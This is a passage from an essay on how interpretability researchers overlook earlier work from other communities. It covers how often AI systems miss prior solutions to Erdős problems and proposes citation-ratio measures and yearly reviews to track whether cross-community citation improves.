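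AI systems also miss earlier work. The wiki lists 57 problems on which AI worked largely alone and nobody has found comparable literature, and 24 on which someone found comparable literature afterwards. If no problem is on both lists, earlier work turned up later in 24 of 81 cases (about 30%). The systems may not have searched first, and people may yet find more precedents, so this figure doesn't measure how often literature searches fail. The wiki also doesn't record how many problems people tried, and its entries include incorrect and unverified results.

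Human readers still find some earlier solutions that AI misses. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a volunteer known as KoishiChan who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was thought to have solved first. KoishiChan found none for problem 728, but according to the paper, that doesn't prove that none exists.

Interpretability would be a harder test than mathematics, because an earlier method may match a new one only in part, while a mathematical problem has an exact statement. To test a model, researchers could describe a method without its name, limit the search to papers published before it, and count both the known precedents the model finds and the irrelevant papers it suggests. They would need obscure examples, because current models' training data may include recent surveys that discuss SPINE or amnesic probing. Until someone runs such a test, AI search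 is an easy way to get a list of papers to read, but a search that finds no precedents is weak evidence that a method is new.

### Measuring success

If these remedies work, researchers should start to cite relevant work from other communities more often. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, measured such citations among papers from NLP conferences, vision conferences and NeurIPS, using the ratio

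(observed citations) / (citations expected if authors chose papers at random)

In 2022–2024, vision papers cited NLP papers at 0.11 of the rate expected if citations were chosen at random. If 40% of the available papers were about NLP, that would mean four or five of every 100 citations instead of 40. NeurIPS papers cited vision papers at 0.65 of the expected rate and NLP papers at 0.38. Each group cited its own papers about twice as often as expected.

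These figures cover all research in the three areas, so they are only a baseline. For interpretability, someone could calculate the ratio each year for the ACL community, the mechanistic community and vision researchers, to see whether it rose after ACL's rule change or the 2025 shared task. Mosbach and colleagues have already built much of what this calculation would need. They assembled a graph of 185,384 papers and trained a classifier that recognized interpretability papers with 78% and 88% accuracy on two test sets. The count would also have to include forum posts.

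Safety researchers already cited the classics, so the total number of citations could rise without much improvement. A better measure would be how often they cite NLP interpretability research from the previous five years.

Researchers can cite a warning and still ignore it, so citations should be only part of the assessment. Each year, readers from another community could examine a sample of papers and record how many leave out the closest earlier method or fail to test against it. They could also record the time between a published warning and the first check on a new method. For SAEs, these delays were as long as a year and a half, so a few months would be clear progress.
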